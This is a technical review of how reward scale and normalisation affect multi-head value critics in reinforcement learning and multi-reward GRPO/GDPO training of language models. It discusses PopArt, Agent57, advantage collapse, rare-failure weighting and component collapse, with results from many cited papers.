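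Adam, the optimiser that SAC-D used, hides much of this problem in an agent with one head. It divides each parameter's step by the recent size of that parameter's gradient, so multiplying the reward by 100 has little effect on the steps. But with several heads, each trunk parameter receives the sum of the heads' gradients, and Adam rescales that sum without changing each head's share of it.

In *Return-based Scaling* (2021), Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues tested both cases on 57 Atari games. Their multi-head agent had ten heads on one trunk, one for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 1 and two reward types, raw game points and rewards clipped to between −1 and 1. In each episode, a selection rule chose one head to determine the agent's actions. The agent never added the heads' values together, so any harm from the mismatch had to come through training.

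The heads' typical losses differed about 100-fold between discount factors, and by even more between raw and clipped rewards. Without any correction, the ten-head agent performed about as well as an agent with one head. Schaul and colleagues then divided each head's temporal-difference errors by a scale σ, where

σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) E[G²].

Here R is the reward and G is the return. The discount γ varies because it drops to zero when an episode ends. Multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies σ by 100, so the scaled errors stay the same.

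This correction greatly improved the ten-head agent but made no meaningful difference to the one-head agent, as expected from the account of Adam. Across the games as a whole, it made all ten heads' predictions more accurate, including those of the heads that had dominated the loss. The researchers ran each version only once per game, but the difference across all games was large. This result is the most direct evidence that mismatched heads on a shared trunk can cancel the benefit of having several heads.

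### Separate networks for novelty and game score

A more drastic remedy is to remove the shared trunk. Never Give Up (NGU), an Atari agent, learns from the game's reward for scoring points, rᵉ, and from a reward it generates for reaching unfamiliar situations, rⁱ. It learns 32 policies, each of which maximises rᵉ + βrⁱ, where β is that policy's weight on novelty. One network takes the policy's number as an input and predicts that policy's total value.

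Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, report that NGU could be unstable and fail to learn these values even in simple environments. This happened especially when the two rewards differed in both size and frequency, or when one was noisier than the other. Their own agent, Agent57, has two networks with the same design but no shared parameters, one for each reward, and adds their outputs:

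Q = Qᵉ + βQⁱ.

Both networks evaluate the policy that is greedy for this total, so they are shared-policy heads without a shared trunk.

The researchers tested the change in a small environment called "random coin", an empty 15 × 15 room with a coin in a random place. Reaching the coin earns 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts up to 200 steps. A policy with β = 0 should go straight to the coin, while one with a large β should avoid it and visit the rest of the room, because taking the coin ends its chance to see anything new.

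When NGU was trained with one network, its β = 0 policy had more and more trouble reaching the coin as the largest β in the family increased. With two networks, the agent coped far better with large novelty weights. Since novelty has no weight in the β = 0 policy's choice of actions, it could only have harmed that policy through training. The effect depends on the coin ending the episode, because otherwise both kinds of policy could begin by collecting it.

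Removing the split from Agent57 also reduced its average score, capped at human level, by more than 20 per cent on ten difficult Atari games. In Surround, where capturing the opponent earns a reward but returns the player to the starting position, NGU scored about as well as random play, but its score was nearly optimal with separate networks.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues proved that with exact updates the total reaches the same optimal values as a single learner, as it does for other shared-policy heads. This gain must therefore come from how the networks represent and learn the values, not from a different objective. Each network can adapt to the scale and noise of its own reward, and each has its own optimiser state, such as Adam's record of recent gradient sizes. The extra capacity of a second network may also have helped.

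Agent57 was the first agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, but it needed 78 billion frames. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, reduced this to 390 million, and one of their changes was to restore the shared trunk. Separate networks take more compute to run and can't share basic features of the screen. The new agent, MEME, has separate heads for game reward and novelty but trains them on the error in their total.

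With neural networks, these two ways of training are no longer equivalent. Opposite errors in the two heads can cancel in the combined loss, as they did for DQN on the fruit task. Kapturowski and colleagues accept that the two parts therefore lose their strict meaning. They argue that training should get the total right, since the agent acts on the total. In tests on eight games, the combined loss tended to make learning more efficient.

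MEME also divides the errors for each of its 32 policies by their standard deviation. Removing this step hurt performance overall, but less than removing other improvements did. The researchers suspect that it overlaps with other stabilising features, such as a limit on how far values can move from those of an earlier copy of the network. Their results show that an agent can perform well without complete separation, although MEME gives up accurate component values.

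*Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues, 2022) trains two separate policies. One explores using both the task reward and a novelty reward, and the other learns from the same experience using only the task reward. In the paper's tests, this made the agent less sensitive to the size of the novelty reward, and some versions needed up to about 40 per cent fewer interactions. But the second policy learns from actions it might not have chosen, and training could become unstable when the two policies diverged.

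### PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to keep the network but remove the effect of scale. Their method is PopArt, short for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". It splits a head's prediction into a normalised output, u · h + b, and two numbers that convert this output back into real units:

Q = σ(u · h + b) + μ.

For each new target y, PopArt takes three steps.

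1. It updates running averages of the target and its square, μ ← (1 − η)μ + ηy and ν ← (1 − η)ν + ηy², and sets σ = √(ν − μ²). The constant η controls how fast they change.
2. It adjusts the last layer to cancel the effect of this update on existing predictions. The weights u become (σ_old/σ_new)u, and the offset b becomes (σ_old b + μ_old − μ_new)/σ_new.
3. It trains the normalised output towards the normalised target, (y − μ)/σ.

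Without the second step, new statistics would change the value of every state at once. Suppose μ = 0, σ = 1 and the normalised output for some state is 2, so its value is 2. If a run of large targets moves μ to 5 and σ to 10, the same output would give a value of 10 × 2 + 5 = 25. The second step changes the output to (2 − 5)/10 = −0.3, which keeps the value at 10 × (−0.3) + 5 = 2.

PopArt cancels both factors of c in the trunk's gradient, because neither the normalised error nor the normalised head's weights grow with the reward. Van Hasselt and colleagues proved that, under plain gradient descent, PopArt is equivalent to dividing the trunk's updates by σ² and leaving the last layer's updates unchanged. PopArt updates its statistics before the network trains on a target, so the normalised target has magnitude at most √((1 − η)/η). With η = 0.0001, this limit is about 100, however large the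 original target. That offers some protection against rare large errors like those on Ant.

The researchers tried PopArt on an improved DQN, training a separate single-head agent on each of 57 Atari games. Earlier agents had clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so eating a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man counted as much as eating a ghost. Without clipping, typical gradient sizes varied across games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit them all. PopArt reduced that factor to less than 100. With PopArt, the agent did at least as well as the clipped agent on 32 of the 57 games, and in Ms. Pac-Man it learned to hunt ghosts. It did worse on the rest, partly because removing the clipping changes what the agent is trying to maximise.

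Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) extended the method to several heads in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*. They trained one agent on all 57 games, with a separate value head, μ and σ for each game. The table gives the median score across games, where 100 per cent is human performance.

| Rewards | Without PopArt | With PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| Clipped | 59.7% | 110.7% |
| Original | 0.3% | 107.0% |

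Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the 0.3 per cent, because the researchers tuned both agents with an automatic search. PopArt nearly doubled the score even with clipped rewards. Clipping limits each reward, but a game that gives rewards often still produces much larger returns than one that gives them rarely.

Hessel and colleagues also divide the policy's updates by each game's σ, so that every game has a similar effect on the policy. This is reasonable for games because the agent never has to trade one off against another. In a robot that balances speed against falls, the same division would change how much each reward component counts, just as normalising separate critics' advantages does. A designer can avoid this by using PopArt only to train the critic. The heads' outputs are still in their original units, so the agent can combine them with the original weights.

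PopArt is also sensitive to how quickly its statistics change. In the ten-head experiment, Schaul and colleagues found that applying PopArt to each head helped, but its median score was far below that of their own method. On Asterix, PopArt collapsed repeatedly. The game's score counter resets at a million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. PopArt's averages of recent data jump after each reset, while their method uses statistics from all past experience and stayed stable.

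*Observe and Look Further* (2018) reports that PopArt did significantly worse than its agent's own method, and suggests that this was because highly rewarding states appeared from the start of training, before PopArt's statistics had adapted. The theoretical limit on normalised targets would help little in that case, since a normalised target of 100 is still very large when most are around 1.

To handle large values, Agent57 instead trains on values passed through a squashing function, which is close to √(|x| + 1) − 1 with the sign of x restored. This turns 10,000 into about 99 and 100 into about 9, so a hundredfold difference becomes roughly elevenfold. The function needs no running statistics, but it only reduces the mismatch.

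### Predicting probabilities instead of a number

Many recent critics replace the squared error with a categorical loss. The head has a fixed set of possible values, called bins, and assigns a probability to each. Its prediction is the average of the bins, weighted by these probabilities. With bins at 0, 50 and 100, for example, training can represent a target of 30 as a probability of 0.4 on the bin at 0 and 0.6 on the bin at 50, since 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 50 = 30. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, then measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the target ones.

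A cross-entropy loss over bins limits the effect of a large error. For each bin, the gradient at the head's output is the predicted probability minus the target probability, which lies between −1 and 1. With a squared error, the gradient grows with the size of the error. The head's weights also don't have to grow in proportion to the reward, because the bin values set the scale of its predictions.

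But a categorical loss doesn't balance the components by itself. Suppose two heads use bins spaced 100 apart, and the returns are around 5,000 for one and between 0 and 1 for the other. For the small component, a change in return from 0 to 1 moves only 0.01 of the probability from one bin to the next, so its gradients are tiny. Narrower bins would help the small component, but the same number of them might not reach 5,000. The rewards still need to be on a similar scale, or each head needs its own range of bins.

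### How far the problem persists in newer agents

*Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) cites *Stop Regressing* (2024), a paper on training value functions by classification, among its evidence that categorical losses and reward normalisation stabilise learning across different rewards. Its own method stores the reward components of each step and trains the agent on many combinations of them. The agent receives a label for the current combination, and always uses the original combination when it acts.

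The method had no reported instability beyond that of the underlying algorithms. On 23 simulated control tasks, it improved the final performance of SimbaV2, a recent agent with normalised rewards and a categorical loss, by about 10 per cent. The method needed a large enough critic, with a significant gain at 2.5 million parameters and none at 0.3 million.

This is encouraging, but the test was mild. In the experiments that varied the reward weights, each weight ranged from a quarter to four times its original value. The largest possible ratio is therefore 16, which gives a ratio of at most 256 in the trunk's gradient, compared with 10,000 for a hundredfold mismatch. The method also improved DrQ-v2, an agent that learns from images with an ordinary squared error and no reward normalisation, so modern critics can't be the only reason training stayed stable. The narrow range of rewards may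 have been enough to keep it stable.

To help SimbaV2 learn the different rewards, Nauman and colleagues kept separate normalisation statistics for each combination of rewards, much as Hessel and colleagues had done for each game. In one comparison, separate heads for different rewards worked about as well as labels. But each head predicted the value of a complete reward, so the agent never had to add their predictions together to choose an action.

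A closer test would use a modern critic with one head per component, multiply one component's reward by 100 and divide its weight by 100. The best behaviour would stay the same, so any loss of performance would come from training. Comparing runs with and without separate normalisation for each head would show whether a larger critic and a categorical loss are enough to handle the scale mismatch without it.

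## Normalising several rewards when training language models

Scale mismatch can affect GRPO even though it has no value heads. When developers add several rewards together and then normalise the sum, a reward that varies a lot can dominate one that varies little. Adding the rewards before normalising can also cause advantage collapse, in which different combinations of rewards produce the same training signal.

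### Advantage collapse

Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced GDPO in January 2026. They illustrate advantage collapse with two responses to one prompt, each scored 0 or 1 on two rewards, so a response's total is 0, 1 or 2.

| Totals of the two responses | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
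| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by one less than the number of responses. Liu and colleagues argue that the signal should be stronger when one response earns both rewards and the other earns neither than when one response is ahead on a single reward. GRPO does not produce a stronger signal in the first case.

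GDPO normalises before adding. If response j scores rₖⱼ on reward k, and the group's scores on that reward have mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ, its advantage is

Aⱼ = Σₖ wₖ (rₖⱼ − μₖ) / σₖ.

GDPO then normalises these advantages across the whole batch of prompts. Each group's advantages already average zero, so this step only rescales them, which stops them from growing as developers add rewards. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to modify molecules, also found it important for stable training.

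The two-response example exaggerates the problem. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, dividing by the standard deviation of two scores leaves only the sign of their difference. If three responses score 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives them −1, 0 and +1, which keeps all three distinct. Larger groups still lose the comparison between prompts, since totals of 0, 0, 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0, 0, 0 and 2.

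Another of Liu and colleagues' examples is wrong. Three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no signal. GDPO's advantages are also zero, although they write that these would be non-zero, because the normalised scores (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) cancel at equal weights. Zero is arguably the right answer, since each response earned one of two equally important rewards.

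With three rewards, the cancellation can be incomplete. Suppose each of four responses earns exactly one reward: two earn the first, one earns the second and one earns the third. GRPO again gives no signal, while GDPO gives −0.13 to the two responses that earned the first reward and +0.13 to the other two. The extra information in GDPO's signal is a preference for rewards that fewer responses in the group earned.

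Within a group, GDPO ranks responses by a weighted sum of their rewards, just as GRPO does, but the weight on reward k is wₖ/σₖ instead of wₖ. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) therefore describes GDPO as implicit reward weighting. GDPO doesn't remove conflicts between objectives, so performance on one can still get worse if responses that score well on the others tend to score badly on it.

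Liu and colleagues also count how many distinct advantages each method can produce, and GDPO can produce many more. *LightningRL* (2026) finds that separate normalisation substantially reduces the share of response pairs in a group that have almost equal advantages during training. But finer distinctions are useful only if they match what the developer wants, and testing that requires training models.

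### Tool calling and mathematics

For tool calling, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, using four responses per question. Each response received a format reward of 0 or 1 for its layout and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 for how well its tool calls matched the right ones. Results for the trained models are averages over five runs.

| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
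|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a model twice as large, GDPO's lead over GRPO shrank to 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in format.

The 0 per cent result is evidence against the idea that a finer signal is enough, because leaving out the division also produces more distinct advantages than ordinary GRPO. A likely explanation is that, without the division, prompts where correctness varies dominate training. When all four responses to a prompt are equally correct, only the format reward varies, and by at most 1, whereas correctness can vary by up to 6 on other prompts. Dividing by the standard deviation brings these differences to a similar scale.

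Whether dividing by the standard deviation helps seems to depend on the rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) finds that it speeds up learning when the spread of rewards differs between prompts and brings no gain otherwise. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports faster improvement without it. That paper used graded rewards rather than pass-or-fail ones, and the division makes scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 as far apart as 0, 0.5 and 1.

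For mathematics, Liu and colleagues used 16 responses per problem. They gave each response a reward of 0 or 1 for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME, a difficult school competition, with the share of responses over the length limit in brackets.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
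| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO made the models' responses much shorter and reduced their accuracy less than GRPO did, but no model became more accurate on AIME than before training. When the smallest model was trained with GRPO, its correctness score fell after about 400 steps, while the longest response in each batch grew sharply. With GDPO, its correctness score kept improving and the longest responses kept getting shorter.

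Liu and colleagues write that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. It did better on length on every mathematics benchmark, but not consistently on accuracy. Across the two larger models and the four benchmarks other than AIME, GRPO was more accurate in four comparisons, GDPO was more accurate in three, and they tied in one, with every difference under one point. The smallest model's gain of 6.3 points on the 2024 AIME amounts to about two of the test's 30 problems, and the results table does not include the spread between training runs.

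Other groups have also found gains with GDPO. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. They report accuracy about 2 per cent higher on average with GDPO than with GRPO.

### When one reward varies more than another

Normalising each reward separately directly corrects scale mismatch. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *MO-GRPO*, four months before GDPO and without GDPO's batch step. They proved that, in large groups with uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between a reward and GRPO's advantage equals that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the advantage mostly follows the second reward. Normalising them separately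 makes both correlations 0.71.

One experiment tested this on translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. A small Llama model trained with GRPO to translate English into Japanese eventually stopped using Japanese and replied in simple English, which earned a readability score of 0.99. For translation into Chinese, 14.7 per cent of outputs were in another language before training. That share rose to 68.7 per cent with GRPO, but fell to 5.6 per cent when the rewards were normalised separately.

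Much of this gap came from a flaw in the readability reward, which gave high scores to text in the wrong language. Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for outputs that weren't in Chinese, and the share of these outputs fell to 1.2 per cent with GRPO and 0.6 per cent with separate normalisation. A language model then rated GRPO's translations better than the untrained model's 71.5 per cent of the time, up from 33.2 per cent before the penalty. For separate normalisation, the figure rose from 71.7 to 74.0 per cent.

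They also tried measuring each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and using those fixed values throughout training. This worked almost as well, which suggests that the rewards need comparable scales but not statistics recomputed for every group. However, other translation data had different statistics, and a mismatch made learning unstable.

### Rare failures count for more

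A fixed scale avoids a side effect of normalising within each group. When almost all the responses in a group earn a reward, its standard deviation is small, and dividing by a small number gives the few exceptions large scores. If 8 of 16 responses meet a length limit, those 8 score +0.97 and the other 8 score −0.97. If 15 meet it, they each score +0.25 and the one that fails scores −3.75.

Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct, and one of those 8 is the only response over the length limit. The advantages before the batch step are as follows.

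| Response | Number | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO, with length rewarded only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 7 | +1.10 | +1.22 | +2.07 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | −0.85 | −2.78 | +0.11 |
| Wrong but short | 8 | −0.85 | −0.72 | −1.82 |

GRPO scores a long correct answer and a short wrong one the same, because each earned one of the two rewards. GDPO penalises the long correct answer almost four times as heavily as the wrong ones, although the developer gave the two rewards equal weight. This heavy penalty for rare failures is consistent with the tight control of length in Liu and colleagues' experiments. It also means that a reward the model almost always earns can keep pulling it away from one it earns less often.

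Small differences in reward may also be noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other factors being equal, the minimum error in GRPO's estimate of the policy update grows as the spread of rewards on a prompt shrinks. The proof concerns a single reward, but GDPO divides by each reward's spread separately, so the responses in a group can all score the same on one reward even if their totals vary widely.

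Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce the weight of rewards that are close to their maximum. If a reward's batch average is a fraction s of the way from its minimum to its maximum, they multiply its weight by (1 − s)^γ. Here γ controls the strength of the correction and is not the discount factor. With γ = 0.75 and the example's batch averages, the long correct answer again outscores the short wrong ones, +0.11 to −0.54.

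They trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model using rewards for correctness and length, with two or three runs per method. Accuracy is averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 2,212 |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 834 |
| GDPO | 42.6% | 487 |
| Saturation-aware weights | 49.9% | 856 |

These experiments, by a separate group, confirm GDPO's advantage over GRPO on both accuracy and length. GDPO still scored five points lower than the untrained model. The new weights avoided that loss but produced longer responses than GDPO. Using these weights also requires the developer to know the highest score a model can realistically reach. If some problems are unsolvable, correctness will always look far from mastered.

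### When one reward is easier than another

Normalising rewards separately puts them on the same scale, but one can still be easier to obtain than another. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments, both rewards were 0 or 1, but writing a shorter answer is much easier than solving a competition problem. With both GRPO and GDPO, the smallest model reached an almost perfect length score within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

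Giving the easy reward less weight may have little effect unless the cut is large. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 in the 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong answers on AIME changed by less than half a percentage point with GRPO and by at most 1.3 points with GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

The formulas suggest why. On a hard problem, all the responses may be wrong, so only length varies. Suppose four wrong responses have length rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. GRPO gives them advantages of +0.87, +0.87, −0.87 and −0.87. A weight of 0.25 changes the rewards to 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0, but it also divides the standard deviation by four, so the advantages stay the same. GDPO applies the weight after normalising each reward, so the weight does reduce the push towards shorter answers. But a weight can balance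 two rewards only where both vary, and here the correctness reward is the same for every response, so nothing opposes the push that remains.

Liu and colleagues had more success with a conditioned reward, which rewards the easy objective only when the response also achieves the hard one. A response received the length reward only if it was correct and within 4,000 tokens. On a problem where every response is wrong, neither reward varies, so the model no longer learns to give shorter wrong answers. In the 16-response example, conditioning also ranks the long correct answer above the wrong ones.

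| 7-billion-parameter model on AIME | Accuracy | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the combination of GDPO and conditioning beat the untrained model on AIME. Some of the gain may come from the looser limit, which lets the model reason for longer on hard problems. But GDPO beat GRPO on both measures with the same conditioned reward, so extra length can't explain that difference. Changing the weights also had a more predictable effect. As the researchers reduced the weight on the conditioned reward from 1 to 0.25, the share of overlong answers rose steadily.

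*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, recommends conditioning secondary rewards on correctness instead of normalising each reward separately. None of its four GDPO variants beat a baseline that combined the rewards into a single score and gave the secondary ones only for correct answers. The collection attributes this to normalising five rewards separately, which it says diluted the signal from correctness. This is weak evidence against GDPO, because one of the four runs crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

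Two other methods protect the main reward. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) combines the advantages so that secondary rewards can't reverse the order set by the primary one. *SLIC* (2026), which trains small models to improve analog circuits, compares all candidates on whether their proposed action is valid, but compares performance only among candidates that the simulator could measure. Otherwise the fixed penalty for failed designs would account for most of the spread, and the differences between working designs would look tiny.

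### Uneven and overlapping rewards

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, ran into further problems when training LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. They trained it on mathematics, code, instruction following and general writing at once, with two or three rewards for each, some pass-or-fail and others continuous. They found that GDPO's normalisation often let one response in a group account for most of the training signal, as with the single failure among 16.

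Their method, RDPO, replaces it with two steps. The first, quantile normalisation, sorts the responses by score and takes the logarithm of one plus each scaled gap between neighbours. This shrinks large gaps much more than small ones. It then spaces the responses between 0 and 1 in proportion to the shrunken gaps and converts their positions into values on a bell curve. An outlier still ranks last, but it can't be nearly as far from the rest.

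The other step, whitening, handles correlated rewards. If a helpfulness score and a writing score both rise for the same reasons, their sum counts those reasons twice. RDPO keeps a running estimate of the covariance matrix Σ of the normalised rewards and multiplies each response's vector of advantages by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the components roughly uncorrelated. It then adds the components.

With only two rewards, whitening does less than this description suggests. If they have equal variance after the first step and a correlation of ρ, the whitened advantages add up to

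(A₁ + A₂) / √(1 + ρ).

This is the ordinary sum divided by a constant, so every response to a prompt keeps its rank, but the constant changes how strongly one task counts relative to another. The signal is divided by 1.22 for a pair of rewards with a correlation of 0.5 and multiplied by 1.41 for a pair with a correlation of −0.5. Three of LongCat's four tasks had exactly two rewards, so much of any benefit from whitening probably came from rebalancing the tasks. *CorrGRPO*, which also corrects for correlated rewards, notes that its correction can similarly reduce to a common change of scale when added to GDPO.

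In a test on a smaller model, RDPO scored 83.6 per cent on a benchmark of following explicit instructions, compared with 78.6 for GDPO and 76.5 for GRPO. It was also slightly ahead of GDPO in mathematics and code. Creative writing scores, however, fell with all three methods, from 30.1 before training to 26.1 with GRPO, 24.0 with GDPO and 21.5 with RDPO. On the full-sized LongCat-Flash, RDPO scored 89.0 per cent in creative writing and GRPO 82.5, but Bai and colleagues did not train that model with GDPO. They also reduced the secondary rewards whenever the main score for a task fell below 0.5.

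The largest reported benefit of separate normalisation comes from image captioning. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model at Apple with three continuous rewards: the share of a caption's statements that are correct and refer to something visible, the share of a reference caption's content that the model's caption covers, and the quality of the model's language. They then repeated the training with the rewards summed before normalisation.

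| Version | Correctness and coverage | Usefulness for answering questions | Preference score against other models | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Separate normalisation | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Summed rewards | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |

Training on the summed rewards made the model worse than no training. Ye and colleagues attribute this to advantage collapse, and prove that GRPO can't distinguish responses with the same total. But GDPO can't distinguish responses in a group with the same weighted total either, so its benefit more likely comes from its weights. The researchers gave the language reward only to captions between half and twice the length of the reference. When they removed this condition, the model wrote captions of 81 tokens and scored 39.0 on correctness and coverage. They suspect that it was avoiding mistakes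 by saying less. The model trained on summed rewards also wrote short captions, and may have done so for the same reason.

### A small reward that took over

When an agent rarely succeeds, developers often add an extra reward to guide it, with a small coefficient to keep it from competing with the main reward. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) shows how group normalisation can cancel that coefficient. The title refers to the puzzle of why agents that try to avoid surprise don't retreat to a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens.

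Wang trained Qwen3 models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Success earned 10 points and failure 0. At each step the model also predicted what it would observe next, and earned 0.1 times the change in its accuracy since the previous step. Over a whole attempt these changes add up to at most 0.1, which looks negligible next to the 10 points for success.

But each group contained only four attempts, and on a hard task all four often failed. Suppose their prediction scores are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The coefficient λ scales both the rewards and their standard deviation, so normalisation gives −1.16, −0.39, +0.39 and +1.16 whatever λ is. The model therefore receives a full-sized signal to become more predictable on tasks it can't yet do. As it moves towards familiar situations, it succeeds less often and more groups consist entirely of failures, until the prediction reward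 determines the whole training signal.

The real effect was stronger than in this example. The software normalised all the steps of the four attempts together, up to about 200 values, which allows much larger extremes. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In every case, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9, and the success rate ended at 1 per cent or less. The table gives results for the 4-billion-parameter model on 140 games.

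| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO, no prediction reward (average of three runs) | 44.1% |
| GRPO with prediction reward | 0.7% |
| The same, leaving out groups in which every attempt failed | 40.7% |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 52.9% |
| No prediction reward, without dividing by the standard deviation | 57.9% |
| Prediction reward normalised separately, as in GDPO (two runs) | 27.9%, 32.1% |

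Removing the division prevented the collapse, as did normalising the prediction reward separately, because the coefficient then applies after the division and the division doesn't cancel it. But both runs did worse than training without the prediction reward. Wang also replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance. Success during training fell to 23.4 per cent, compared with 49.5 per cent without any added reward, but never got stuck at zero. Amplified noise was therefore harmful on its own, but complete collapse seems to require a reward that the model can learn to raise.

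The same mechanism probably operated in the tool-calling experiment, but with the opposite result. Dividing by the standard deviation strengthened the small format reward wherever correctness didn't vary, and the model learned the format. Unlike predictable behaviour, a correct format is worth having even when the model fails.

Conditioning the prediction reward on success would remove the signal from groups in which every attempt fails, and would defeat the reward's purpose of guiding the model before it had learned to succeed. Wang found another option in a single run with REINFORCE++, which divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The run with the prediction reward did not collapse, and reached 48.4 per cent during training, compared with 55.2 per cent without the reward. A batch usually contains some successes, so its standard deviation stays large even when a group has none.

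## Component collapse: when the parts stop meaning different things

Splitting a reward is useful only if the parts measure different things. Component collapse, which is distinct from advantage collapse, occurs when a head carries no information or copies another head. The risk is greatest when an algorithm has to discover the components itself.

### Many splits fit one total

For any function f, the parts f and R − f add up to the total reward R, so the total alone doesn't determine the parts. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a small grid game called Monster-Treasure. The agent gains 2 for finding the treasure and loses 2 for bumping into a wandering monster, but it receives only the total. The table gives four ways to split that total into two parts. In the last one, f depends on the agent's column in the grid.

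| Event | Column | Total | Treasure and monster | Half and half | All and nothing | Total plus column, minus column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure | 3 | 2 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 5, −3 |
| Monster | 1 | −2 | 0, −2 | −1, −1 | −2, 0 | −1, −1 |
| Both | 4 | 0 | 2, −2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, −4 |
| Neither | 2 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

All four splits match the total in every row, so training on the total alone doesn't favour the first. If the heads are accurate and share a policy, all four also lead to the same behaviour. A collapsed agent can then score as well as any other, so its score won't reveal the collapse.

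Training each head on its own known reward avoids this ambiguity, because each head then has only one correct answer. Training the heads on the error in their total, as MEME does with game reward and novelty, reintroduces the ambiguity even if each reward is known.

### Parts that an agent can obtain separately

In *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, Grimm and Singh choose between splits by asking what an agent would collect if it pursued one component at a time. Let Uᵢⱼ be the return on component i under the policy that is best for component j. Their method looks for the split that maximises

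J = Σᵢ Uᵢᵢ − Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Uᵢⱼ.

The first term is large when the agent can obtain every component. The second is a penalty for collecting one component while pursuing another.

Suppose an agent has time to reach only one of two fruits, each worth 1. If each fruit is its own component, each policy earns 1 on its own component and 0 on the other, so J = 2. If each fruit's reward is split equally between the components, each policy earns 0.5 on both, so J = 1 − 1 = 0. If one component gets all the reward, its policy earns 1 and the other policy can earn nothing on its own component, so J is at most 1.

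A network gives each component a positive share of the reward in each state, and the shares add up to 1. This rules out the split based on columns, because every component must be zero when the total reward is zero. For the same reason, the method can't separate treasure from monster when the agent meets both at once.

Grimm and Singh first tried the method on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With four components, it could assign each corner to a separate component, but some runs collapsed early in training. One run put all four corners into a single component, and another put three into one component and the fourth into a second. The policy for an empty component has no reward to learn from. If that policy never reaches a reward, training doesn't push the network to assign one to its component, so the component can stay empty.

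To counter this, they gave more weight in J to the components with the lowest values. If two components have values of 2 and 0, their weights are about 0.2 and 9.8. They report that this made collapse much less common but don't say how often it happened with or without the weights. They also trained four splits for each experiment and kept the one with the highest J, so their results show what the method can find but not how reliably it does so.

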